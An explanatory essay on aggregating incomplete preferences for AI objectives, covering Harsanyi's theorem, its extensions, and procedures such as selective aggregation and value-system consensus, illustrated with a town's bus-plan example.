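A resident's ranking of the bus plans doesn't show how strongly she prefers one to another, but her attitude to gambles can. Suppose her favourite plan is A, her least favourite is D, and she thinks C is as good as a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D. C is then 40% of the way up her scale from D to A. If her preferences over lotteries (gambles with known odds) satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, she has a utility function and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility (the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

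Like Aumann's cocoa drinker, she may be unable to name the exact odds. Then her preferences are incomplete, and no single function describes them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in 1944 that a theory without completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop it. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells worked out one version in 1998. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved the version that economists now commonly use.

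They drop completeness, keep transitivity and independence, and slightly strengthen continuity. For anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a set of utility functions *U* such that:

A person ranks *p* at least as high as *q* exactly when *p* has at least as much expected utility as *q* under every function in *U*.

If a person's utility functions disagree about two lotteries, she leaves them unranked. If she can rank every pair, one function is enough. Dubra and colleagues also show that a single function can always respect all of her preferences, as in Aumann's theory, but it also ranks the pairs she leaves unranked, so only the set records which pairs those are.

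The functions need not correspond to anything in the person's mind. Rescaling one of them or adding a weighted average of two of them to the set leaves every comparison unchanged.

### Drawing the set

The bus plans can be plotted on a graph with coverage on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, which puts A at (3, 1) and B at (1, 3). A lottery is plotted at the average of its outcomes' positions, weighted by their probabilities, so a coin toss between A and B is at (2, 2). Let each option's score be *w* × coverage + (1 − *w*) × frequency, where *w* is the weight on coverage. The options that score the same as A lie on a straight line through A, and those above and to the right of the line score higher. Changing *w* tilts the line.

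A resident with one value of *w* has one line, so every option is better than A, worse than A or tied with it. A resident who accepts a range of values has a range of lines that all pass through A. Options above all the lines are better than A, and options below all of them are worse. She can't rank the options in the two wedges between the lines against A. Only the outermost lines matter, so accepting every *w* from 0.4 to 0.8 gives the same ranking as accepting just 0.4 and 0.8.

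With more features, the region of better options becomes a cone with its tip at A. The independence axiom gives the cone straight sides and the same shape wherever its tip is. Continuity means the cone includes its boundary.

This last condition excludes some people, such as the resident who ranks plans by coverage and breaks ties by frequency. If she applies the same rule to lotteries, the points better than A are those even slightly to its right and those directly above it. No set of ordinary utility functions can represent these preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, cover such cases by replacing numerical utilities with values that are only partly ordered.

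### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's theorem makes it look hopeless to combine people's rankings into a complete one. The economist John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result for preferences over lotteries in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose every person and society as a whole have complete preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If society also follows the Pareto principle, its utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones:

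*u*₀ = *θ*₁*u*₁ + … + *θₙuₙ* + a constant, with no negative weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the adding-up to a coin toss. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and coconuts are the least favourite fruit of both. Compare two lotteries:

- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

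Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent too. If two coconuts are worth zero to society, then giving both people the fruit they like must be worth the same as Ann's apple alone plus Bob's strawberry alone.

The weights come from society's preferences. Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as a 70% chance of a banana, her favourite fruit. Then an apple for Ann is worth 70% as much to society as a banana for her. Her weight is the value society places on her getting the banana, which the axioms don't determine.

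*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if society violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to an AI system that acts for many people and concludes that it should maximise such a sum. That conclusion requires everyone's preferences to be complete.

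### One function from each person

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, describe each person by a set of utility functions, and society by another set. They prove that under the Pareto principle, every function in society's set is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no negative weights.

The proof is short if each person's set comes from a finite number of functions, as in the bus example. A 2014 working-paper version suggests treating each of those functions as an artificial person with complete preferences. A pensioner torn between *w* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.8 becomes two artificial pensioners, who agree about two lotteries exactly when the real one can rank them. Harsanyi's theorem applies to the artificial society, so its utility function is a weighted sum of all the artificial people's functions. The two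 artificial pensioners' terms then merge into one, because a weighted average of their functions also belongs to the real pensioner's set.

Other cases need a technical condition called closedness. Without it, a social function might not be a weighted sum, only the limit of a sequence of such sums. Sets that satisfy the condition always exist if people's preferences have enough in common.

### Why agreeing about ties is not enough

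Harsanyi originally assumed only that society is indifferent whenever everyone is. This condition allows negative weights. For example, a council that always did the opposite of what its only resident wanted would satisfy it, because the council would still be indifferent whenever she was.

Danan and colleagues give an example of a stranger result that can occur when people have sets of utility functions. It has four outcomes, labeled P, Q, R and S here, and two people, the second of whom is undecided between two functions.

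| Outcome | Society | Person 1 | Person 2, first function | Person 2, second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Society's function equals person 1's function, plus twice person 2's first function, minus person 2's second function. Person 2 therefore counts both positively and negatively. No single function from person 2's set could replace these two, because the values for Q, R and S force a weight of 1 on each person, and P can then get at most 2, not 4.

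The indifference condition doesn't rule this out, because the two people are both indifferent between two lotteries only if the lotteries are identical. The condition therefore allows society to have any preferences. Suppose society must rank a coin toss between Q and R against a coin toss between P and S. Person 1 is indifferent. Person 2's first function gives both tosses 0.5, and the second gives 0.5 to the toss between Q and R and −0.5 to the other. Neither person would object to ranking the toss between Q and R at least as high, yet society gives it a value of 1 and the other a value of 2. The full Pareto principle removes the negative weights because it forbids this ranking.

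### Choosing the functions can choose the bus plan

Suppose commuters now accept any weight on coverage from 0.1 to 0.4, and pensioners accept any from 0.4 to 0.8. We can leave out Riverside residents because A and B are equally quiet.

Plan A scores 3*w* + (1 − *w*), and plan B scores *w* + 3(1 − *w*), so A leads B by 4*w* − 2. For commuters, the lead runs from −1.6 to −0.4, so they always prefer B. For pensioners, it runs from −0.4 to 1.2, so they have no definite preference. The Pareto principle does not rank A and B.

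Suppose the council wants a single utility function and gives the two groups equal weight. It still has to pick one value of *w* for each group.

| Commuters' *w* | Pensioners' *w* | A's lead for commuters | A's lead for pensioners | Average lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | A |

Every row satisfies the Pareto principle. The second row uses the midpoint of each range, but the axioms give no reason to prefer midpoints, even though they sound neutral. A councillor who wanted plan A could use the last row and truthfully say that she had weighted both groups equally and used only values that each group accepts.

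The finished function doesn't show which utility functions and weights she chose. The first row gives a social function with *w* = 0.45. She would get the same function by picking 0.4 for commuters and 0.8 for pensioners, then giving commuters seven eighths of the weight and pensioners one eighth. Residents who want to check whether an AI system's objective treats them fairly therefore need to see the selected functions and the weights as well as the final formula.

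Society's ranking can also be more complete than those of its members. The council's function with *w* = 0.45 ranks every plan, although pensioners can't choose between A and B. Society's ranking can also be less complete. If commuters settled on *w* = 0.2 and pensioners on *w* = 0.7, each group would rank every plan, but a council that refused to fix the groups' relative weights would keep every *w* from 0.2 to 0.7 and leave A and B unranked.

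### Limiting the selection

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) proposes a second principle, Pareto*, that limits the council's freedom. If no person ranks one option at least as high as another, society must not do so either. Commuters prefer B to A, and pensioners leave the pair unranked, so neither group ranks A at least as high as B. The last row of the table therefore breaks the rule.

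Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if all the functions share at least one strict preference, as they do here for A over C, Pareto* holds exactly when society's set contains a weighted sum of every combination of people's functions. Pareto* thus limits which functions society may remove, whereas the original Pareto principle limits which it may add. In particular, society must keep any function that everyone accepts. Both groups accept *w* = 0.4, which puts B ahead of A by 0.4, so the council can prefer B or leave the pair unranked, but it can't prefer A.

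This seems right for A and B, because only the commuters have a firm view. But if everyone is torn about a pair, Pareto* requires society to leave it unranked too, so a council that accepts Pareto* can't always have a single utility function.

Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, finds a similar limit by requiring one rule that works for any preferences people might have. Mongin (1994) showed that such a rule can exist when preferences are complete. If the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people assign to those two, the rule is a weighted sum whose weights stay the same whatever people's preferences are. Danan proves that when each person has a set of utility functions, no such rule can give society complete preferences that satisfy independence, unless it ranks all options as equal.

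Suppose the functions in each group's set put A's lead over B anywhere from −2 to 2. Swapping A and B leaves this description unchanged, so a complete ranking has to tie them. Danan shows that, under these conditions, a comparison that holds for a wide range of leads also holds for any narrower range inside it. So A and B must also tie for the commuters and pensioners in the table, as they would even if everyone firmly preferred B.

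Dropping completeness avoids this result. Society can fix a set of acceptable group weights, keep every function in each person's set, and rank two options only when all the resulting sums put them in the same order. With equal weights on the two groups, *w* ranges from 0.25 to 0.6, which leaves A and B unranked. Danan also describes rules that keep completeness and weaken independence, for example by judging each option by its lowest sum.

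All of these results assume that people agree about the probabilities. Suppose commuters think a new route has a 60% to 80% chance of attracting enough passengers, while pensioners put the chance at 20% to 40%. According to Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), the Pareto principle then requires society's beliefs to be ones that everybody with a positive weight accepts. The two groups' ranges don't overlap, so one group would get no weight. Aggregating values this way is much safer if the council first settles the facts, or at least separates disagreements about passenger numbers from disagreements about what matters.

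### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Equal weights are meaningful only if the groups' utilities have a common unit. The council needs to know whether commuters gain more from replacing A with B than pensioners lose, but not which group is better off overall.

The bus scores appear to have a common unit because, by convention, everyone's weights on coverage and frequency add up to one. A pensioner who can't walk to a distant stop may care far more about the bus service overall than a commuter who also owns a car, but the convention gives both the same total weight.

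Another convention is to scale each person's utilities so that her worst available option gets 0 and her best gets 1, and then add them up. This is relative utilitarianism, which Karni and Weymark (2024) derive by building on Harsanyi's theorem. If all four plans are available and the council picks 0.2 and 0.7, B still wins. But if the bus company withdraws C and D, the gap between A and B becomes 1 for each group, and the two plans tie. The result changes because the scaling depends on which options are available.

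The council could instead make the comparisons directly. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, start with people who have complete preferences and assume that some pairs can also agree on a complete joint ranking. Each joint ranking implies an exchange rate between the pair's utilities. They mainly require that if two separate groups both prefer one option to another, so does the combined group. The rates must then be consistent, so if a unit of a commuter's utility is worth two of a pensioner's, and a unit of a pensioner's is worth three of a riverside resident's, a unit of the commuter's must be worth six of the riverside resident's.

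In an earlier version from 2000, they note that *n* − 1 such comparisons are enough to fix the weights for *n* people, provided the comparisons link everyone together. Three groups would need only two. Someone still has to judge each exchange, and this is harder when people are torn, because a rate of exchange between commuters and pensioners applies to only one function for each. The council must therefore choose the functions before it can set the rate.

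### Is the weighted sum utilitarian?

Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being, because it also reflects attitudes to risk.

For example, suppose three bus plans would give a pensioner 0, 25 and 100 units of well-being. She is cautious, and thinks the middle plan is exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two. Her utility for the middle plan is therefore halfway between her utilities for the others, as it would be if her utility were the square root of her well-being (0, 5 and 10). If everyone were like her, Harsanyi's sum would add up square roots, so it would count a gain in well-being for a badly off person more than the same gain for a well-off one, which utilitarians reject.

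According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists who already rejected utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that before decision theory, utilitarians had no settled way to say that one improvement in a person's life was twice as large as another. Harsanyi supplied one, so the dispute is mostly about the meaning of a word. Greaves accepts a separate objection, that Harsanyi's theorem supports only a weighted sum of well-being and doesn't show that the weights should be equal.

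Greaves's defence may settle whether Harsanyi was justified in calling his theory "utilitarianism", but it doesn't help the council much. The council needs to know whether a resident's caution about gambles should affect how much weight her bus stop gets relative to someone else's, and choosing a definition of well-being won't justify the answer to the people who lose.

The sum also ignores how utility is distributed, which Fleurbaey calls its most disturbing feature in *Assessing risky social situations*. In the fruit example, the first lottery leaves Ann and Bob equally fortunate or equally unfortunate, while the second always leaves only one of them with a coconut. Someone who cares about equality could prefer the first, but Harsanyi's assumptions imply that the two are equally good.

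A similar problem arises if A and B have the same total utility. Tossing a coin between them has the same expected total, so a council that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer the toss to imposing A. Many people would think the toss fairer to commuters. Fleurbaey points out that anyone who builds in a concern for equality must give up either the Pareto principle for lotteries or the requirement that society maximise expected utility. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave up the expected-utility requirement, applying the concern for equality to people's expected utilities. The council can then prefer the coin toss, but its preferences no longer satisfy independence.

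## Which aggregation procedures have been built, and how do they perform?

Researchers have built several procedures that a council could run on survey answers once it has settled on its principles. Some leave disputed pairs unranked, some look for a compromise, and others sort people into groups and give each group its own ranking.

### Ranking only what most people accept

*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) lets the user set a dissent limit below one half. This limit is the largest share of people that any single comparison may overrule. The method then sorts the options into tiers. Each option ranks above everything in lower tiers and is unranked against the others in its own tier.

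The method has four steps:

1. For each pair of options, count the people who rank the first at least as high as the second, and the people who rank the second at least as high as the first. People who are indifferent count both times.
2. If more people than the limit allows rank *x* at least as high as *y*, draw an arrow from *x* to *y*. The arrow means that *y* may not go above *x*.
3. If the arrows form a cycle, put every option in the cycle into one tier.
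4. Order the tiers so that the remaining arrows all point downwards.

With the three bus groups, the counts are:

| Pair | Groups ranking the first at least as high | Groups ranking the second at least as high | Arrows with a limit of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 2 | both ways |
| A, C | 3 | 1 | A to C |
| A, D | 2 | 1 | A to D |
| B, C | 2 | 1 | B to C |
| B, D | 3 | 1 | B to D |
| C, D | 2 | 2 | both ways |

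With a limit of one third, the town can overrule one group on each comparison, so an arrow needs at least two groups. A and B form the top tier, and C and D the bottom. The town now ranks A above D, which overrules the commuters, and B above C, which overrules the pensioners.

With a limit of zero, one group is enough for an arrow. Every count in the table is at least 1, so all four plans end up in a single tier. The unanimity rule does better here, because it ranks A above C and B above D. One reason for the difference is that the method counts ties as dissent, so commuters' indifference between A and C keeps A from going above C. But the plans would share a tier even if the method ignored ties. Commuters prefer B to A, so A can't go above B, and pensioners prefer C to B, so B can't go above C. Therefore, A can't go above C.

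The underlying problem is that tiers can't express two separate chains, because if A shares a tier with D, and D shares one with C, then A and C share one too. A tiered ranking has the same structure as a complete ranking with ties, except that a tie means "no comparison". It therefore can't express the small-improvement pattern either, in which A+ is better than A and B is unranked against both. In the bus town, no limit below one half puts A+ above A, because two of the three groups, pensioners and commuters, don't care about quiet. They count as dissenters, although nobody prefers A.

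### What the method guarantees

For any limit below one half, exactly one tiered ranking makes as many comparisons as the limit allows, and the four steps find it. Raising the limit can only split tiers. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, some limit below one half puts that option alone at the top. If majority preferences form a cycle, as with plans J, K and L, the options in the cycle share a tier at every such limit.

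The method treats a missing answer as a tie, and counts ties as dissent. This is cautious, because no comparison it makes can turn out wrong once the missing answers arrive. It also makes the method very sensitive to whether people are offered a "can't decide" button. On the kidney question where forced answers split 54 to 6, the method would rank the two patients with a 10% limit on dissent. But more than half of the people allowed to flip a coin did so, and if their answers count as ties, the method can't rank the pair under any permitted limit.

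Adding an option can erase the method's comparison between two others, though it never reverses one. In an example from Kadekodi and colleagues, two people agree that one option is better than another. A third option is then added, which one person thinks is exactly as good as the better option and the other thinks is exactly as good as the worse one. The method now puts all three in one tier at every limit, although both people still prefer the first option to the second. It therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, and a bus company could undo an agreed comparison by proposing another plan.

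The limit also applies to each comparison separately. With a limit of one third, the bus ranking overrules two of the three groups on at least one comparison each. In another town, the same third of residents could lose every comparison they dispute.

### Tests on real preferences

Kadekodi and colleagues ran the method on five datasets. The table shows how many pairs the method ranked with no dissent allowed and with the highest dissent limit below one half.

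| Options | People or source rankings | Pairs ranked, no dissent | Pairs ranked, highest limit | Tiers, highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 basketball coaches | 100 | 0% | 71.4% | 4 |
| 39 seasons of *Survivor* | 6 | 5.1% | 57.5% | 5 |
| 20 law schools | 5 | 59.5% | 95.8% | 15 |
| 175 computer science departments | 5 | 0% | 4.5% | 3 |
| 10 kinds of sushi | 5,000 | 0% | 100% | 10 |

Requiring unanimity left every pair unranked in three of the five datasets. The sushi data could be fully ranked only by overruling close to half of the people on some pairs. For the long list of computer science departments, the five source rankings, one for each research subfield, conflict so much that cycles leave 95.5% of pairs unranked even at the highest limit.

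The researchers also tested whether the rankings changed when they dropped or flipped a tenth of the individual preferences, running each test 100 times. The selective rankings reversed no comparisons, whereas Kemeny's method, which looks for the full ranking with the least total disagreement, reversed 29.5% of its law-school comparisons when preferences were dropped. But selective rankings can lose comparisons altogether. At the highest limit, dropping a tenth of the preferences typically erased every comparison in four of the five datasets, which is safer than reversing them but leaves a council with nothing to act on.

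In a second experiment, Kadekodi and colleagues used the method to label training data for an AI system. They started with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had labeled as toxic or not. They combined the labels of five people, trained a small language model on the combined labels, and compared its predictions with the labels of the other 118. They measured error as the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so random guessing scores 50%.

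The selective labels had an error of 28.2% against the five people's own labels, compared with 37.8% for majority vote. The model trained on them had an error of 39.9% on the other 118 people, compared with 44.5% for a model trained on a version of the Borda count, which scores each conversation by its pairwise wins. Its error was 40% or less for about 60% of these 118 people, compared with about 20% with either majority vote or Borda.

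These gains are fairly large, but the experiment doesn't test the method's main guarantee. Yes-or-no labels produce many ties, so the researchers ignored ties and, for each pair of conversations, counted only the people who had labelled the two differently. As a result, the dissent limit no longer caps the share of people that a comparison overrules. Only five people supplied the training labels, and a different five might give a different gap.

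### One compromise for everyone

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, start from value systems, which record how much priority each person gives to each value and how well she thinks each option serves it. They look for the single value system closest to everyone's, using a method called ℓₚ-regression. For one number, such as the weight on coverage, the method picks the *x* that minimises

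|*x* − *x*₁|ᵖ + … + |*x* − *xₙ*|ᵖ

where *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the weights of the *n* residents. The parameter *p* controls how much large distances count. With *p* = 1, the method minimises the total distance, which the researchers associate with utilitarianism. As *p* grows, the largest distances dominate, and in the limit (*p* = ∞) the method minimises the distance of whoever is furthest away. They call this end of the range egalitarian.

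Suppose seven residents each give coverage a weight of 0.3, three others each give it 0.9, and all ten give the rest of their weight to frequency.

| *p* | Agreed weight on coverage | Distance from the seven | Distance from the three | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.42 | B |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.36 | A |
| ∞ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A |

With *p* = 1, the majority gets exactly what it wants, and the three residents in the minority could report any weights without changing the result. With *p* = ∞, the agreement is equally far from both groups, regardless of their size. A single resident at 0.9 would pull it to 0.6, just as three do, and if she exaggerated by reporting 1.0, it would move to 0.65. The plan the town runs therefore depends on the choice of *p*, which the residents' answers don't determine.

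Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, applied the method to a Dutch consultation on energy policy and to the European Values Study, a survey of attitudes across Europe. Different values of *p* gave different consensus value systems. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) combines several values of *p* instead of picking one, and reweights them because earlier attempts leaned heavily towards *p* = 1, but someone still has to decide what counts as a balanced combination.

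For any value of *p*, the result is a full set of numbers, so it ranks every pair. However, it may not match any one person's weights. In the example, no resident has a weight of 0.48, 0.54 or 0.6.

### Several agreements instead of one

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that lets people form groups with separate agreements. Each person has a value system and two bounds on how far the agreed weights and the agreed judgments may be from hers. The procedure links two people if the distances between them are within both people's bounds. In each round, each person's value system moves a little towards those of the people she is linked to, while her original values pull it back. The procedure then checks the distances again and adds or cuts links. Eventually the people in each connected group settle on one value system.

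The original values don't pull equally hard on everyone. If a person's own weight on a value is *ωᵢ* and the group's is *ω*, her loss on that value is

((*ω* − *ωᵢ*)/(1 − *ωᵢ*))²

so she resists most on the values she cares about most. For the ten residents, adding up the losses on coverage and frequency makes each of the three pull about eight times as hard as each of the seven. If their bounds were wide enough to put all ten in one group, the agreed weight on coverage would be 0.76, and the town would run plan A. This may be reasonable if the three really care about little else, but it rewards people for exaggerating.

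With narrower bounds, the residents would split into two groups, one for each plan. The bounds are meant to stop anyone from being drawn into an agreement she wouldn't accept. But the procedure only compares linked people's current positions and doesn't check how far each has moved from where she started, so in a large town, a long chain of small differences could move someone further than her bound.

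The researchers tested the procedure on the value systems of 876 people from the Dutch consultation, in which residents of Súdwest-Fryslân had evaluated six energy policies. The participants hadn't stated any bounds, so the researchers set them from the distances between participants. Bounds at the first quartile of those distances gave 45 groups, the median gave 8, the third quartile gave 3, and the maximum gave 1. They preferred the eight groups, which disagreed sharply. One group ranked becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider first among the six policies, and another ranked it last.

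They also compared the groups' agreements with the single agreements from ℓₚ-regression. The utilitarian agreement was very far from some participants. The egalitarian agreement avoided the worst cases, but most participants were closer to their own group's agreement. Some of this improvement comes from using more groups, since 876 groups of one would fit perfectly.

The second test used 36 countries from the European Values Study, each described by how religious its people were and their attitudes to divorce and same-sex parents. With median bounds, the countries formed two groups. The more religious group was mostly Eastern European but included Italy and Portugal, and the other was mainly Western European. Narrower bounds produced 11 groups.

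Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in areas where different groups predominate. That could work for some energy projects, or for a chatbot that answers each user separately. It helps less with buses, because pensioners and commuters live on the same streets. The council would know more about how the town is divided but would still have to choose between the groups' plans.

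### Learning priorities from choices

All of these procedures need people to report rankings or numbers. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, infer the numbers from people's choices. They treat each value as a ranking of options, so "comfort" ranks train journeys from least to most comfortable. They assume that people in a society roughly agree on these rankings but weight the values differently. Their program sorts people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict her choices, then adjusting the weights and the value scores to fit each group better.

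The scores and weights have to be learned together because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. For example, a resident might rank plan A first, B second and C last, where A is best on coverage and worst on frequency, B is the reverse, and C is second on both. The best plan on each feature scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If C scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 on coverage and 0.4 on frequency give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match her ranking. If C scores 0.3 on coverage and 0.7 on frequency, no weights match her ranking, even though the order of the plans on each feature is the same.

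The researchers used 3,492 choices by 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller chose nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. With three groups, the results were:

| Main priority | Travellers | Choices that fit the group's value system |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 81.6% |

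Together, the three value systems fit 84.5% of choices, compared with 80.7% for one. Some of that gain is expected, because the program assigns each traveller to the group that best fits her own choices. But the groups also differed in plausible ways by trip purpose, which the program had no information about. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were almost twice as common in the cost group.

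The researchers counted one route as more comfortable only if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains. This dominance rule gave only a partial preference, leaving 28% of pairs unranked on comfort. The program could rank those pairs in whatever way best predicted people's choices. When it had to describe everyone with one value system, it put 99% of the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that this was partly a result of that freedom. If so, its "comfort" scores may also reflect other reasons for choosing a train.

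A model that did not use the three values fit 96.4% of choices, but its scores matched the rankings by time, cost and comfort only about half the time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of a few simple values is too crude to capture the travellers' preferences fully. They accept the weighted sum's lower accuracy because people can read its weights.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to multi-step tasks and trains a policy for each group. In the study, 15 simulated firefighters balanced professionalism against saving lives no matter what, and 28 simulated car users balanced reaching a destination against safety and comfort. The next table shows how well each method predicted comparisons it hadn't learned from.

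| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing method adapted to form groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| 2026 method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The 2025 method predicted firefighters' preferences well but produced useless behaviour. In the worst case, its behaviour fell about 46 points of utility short of the best available, compared with less than 0.2 for the 2026 method. The 2025 method learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and its scores were unreliable in situations those comparisons didn't cover. The 2026 method keeps asking people to compare examples of what the system is currently doing. A model that predicts people's answers is therefore not necessarily safe to use as an objective. The test may have favoured the 2026 method, because the simulated people followed fixed weighted sums, as that method assumes.

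### Looking for a middle ground

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, work with statements such as "I prefer A to B" and look for other statements that both sides could accept. They assume that each person has an order of importance among features, and moves to the next feature only to break a tie. (A more general version lets people add features together, for example by counting adults and children as humans.) A middle ground is a set of statements that meets five conditions:

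1. The statements are consistent with each other, and they say something that isn't true under every order of importance.
2. If everyone's original statements are consistent together, the middle ground is equivalent to all of them combined.
3. Each statement in it is consistent with every single statement that anyone made.
4. Each statement in it follows from what at least one person said.
5. No stronger set meets the other four conditions.

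One example comes from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a car should save. One person would save one adult and four children over two adults, three children and three dogs, and another would make the opposite choice. A possible middle ground is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. This follows from the first person's preference, and the second could accept it if she chose as she did because of the dogs.

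In the bus example, suppose pensioners say only that A is better than B, and commuters say only the opposite. Pensioners must then rank coverage above frequency. Wherever they rank quiet, they prefer A to D, because A is better on both coverage and quiet. Commuters can accept this if quiet matters most to them. By the same reasoning, the commuters' statement implies that B is better than C, and pensioners can accept that. The middle ground includes both comparisons, as does the tiered ranking with a limit of one third.

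Together, however, the two comparisons imply that quiet is the most important feature. A beats D only if the most important feature is coverage or quiet, and B beats C only if it is frequency or quiet. The middle ground therefore ranks a quiet plan with poor coverage and few buses above a loud one with wide coverage and frequent buses, although neither group said anything about quiet. George and Ozaki point out that their third condition checks statements one at a time, and leave open whether a stronger version would work better.

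A middle ground may not exist. If coverage and frequency are the only features, pensioners might say that frequent buses add nothing to a wide network, while commuters say that wide coverage adds nothing to a frequent service. No statement then meets the conditions. In other cases, several middle grounds contradict each other, and the council would have to choose one.

George and Ozaki prove that, with a strict order of importance, a computer can quickly check whether a middle ground exists by testing two statements for each feature. Nobody has yet found a fast way to construct the middle ground. George and Ozaki also prove that if people can add features together, even checking that a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete. They don't test the procedure on survey data.

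### Choosing between the procedures

The procedures differ in what they ask of people and in who can lose.

| Procedure | Takes in | Puts out | Unranked pairs | Whom it can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective aggregation | each person's view of each pair, including ties | one tiered ranking | kept, but only within tiers | up to the chosen share of people on each comparison |
| ℓₚ-regression | weights and judgments | one value system | none | the minority if *p* is 1; a majority if *p* is high |
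| Decentralised agreements | weights, judgments and bounds | one value system per group | none within a group | people whose groupmates pull harder |
| Learned value systems | choices, and comparisons on each value | one value system per group | filled in during learning | people whose choices don't fit their group |
| Middle grounds | preference statements | a set of statements, several sets or none | kept | nobody on a single statement, but possibly on several together |

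A procedure that accepts partial rankings may still return a complete one. *PreFAIR* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2024) combines rankings that cover different sets of candidates, sometimes with no overlap, into a single consensus ranking. This suits a hiring committee whose members each read some of the applications, but it would hide the fact that a resident is torn between A and B.

For the bus council, selective aggregation is the easiest of these procedures to use and explain. It needs only survey answers, and the council can publish the dissent limit along with the tiers. It should also publish the comparisons that everyone accepts, such as the one favoring quieter engines, because the tiers can omit them.

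## Should the preferences be completed into one utility function?

Selective aggregation leaves A and B unranked in the town's top tier. The council could complete the result into a utility function before giving it to a machine, but it would have to justify choosing one completion over the others. Finding a completion is easier, and economists have even worked out when one can have extra properties. For example, *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives conditions for a convex completion, in which a mixture of two options is never worse than both of them.

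### Armstrong's case for completion

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case for completion in a 2019 research agenda. The agenda sets out how to turn one person's preferences into a single utility function.

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons inside a person's mental models, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. Each compares situations in one respect and holds everything else fixed, much like the "all else equal" statements in a CP-net. *Partial preferences and models* gives the example of deciding whether to walk or run home, where Sweden's GDP doesn't affect the decision as long as it stays within a normal range.

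He looks inside mental models because he thinks behaviour alone can never establish what someone wants. Researchers would find the comparisons by asking about brief hypothetical situations. Longer or more leading questions could create preferences that the person didn't already have.

The agenda then has four main steps:

1. **Extend.** Group similar comparisons and generalise each group to every possible situation. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft everywhere, but it would still cover only that one concern.
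2. **Normalise.** Put the extended preferences on a common scale.
3. **Weight and add.** Multiply each one by how strongly the person holds it, then add them up.
4. **Apply meta-preferences.** These are preferences about preferences. If someone wants to be more generous, her generous preferences get more weight. Some meta-preferences are about the method itself and can change the earlier steps.

Armstrong expects that adding the preferences together will produce compromises between those that conflict. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

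He grants that people's preferences are very far from being a utility function. He still wants to end with one because utility functions tend to stay the same when an agent modifies itself and are easier to move from one agent or situation to another. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather start from a stable synthesis than let an unstable one drift until it settles. He describes the result as constructed rather than discovered, and aims for it to be adequate rather than ideal. He gave this route to safe AI at least a 10% chance of being possible.

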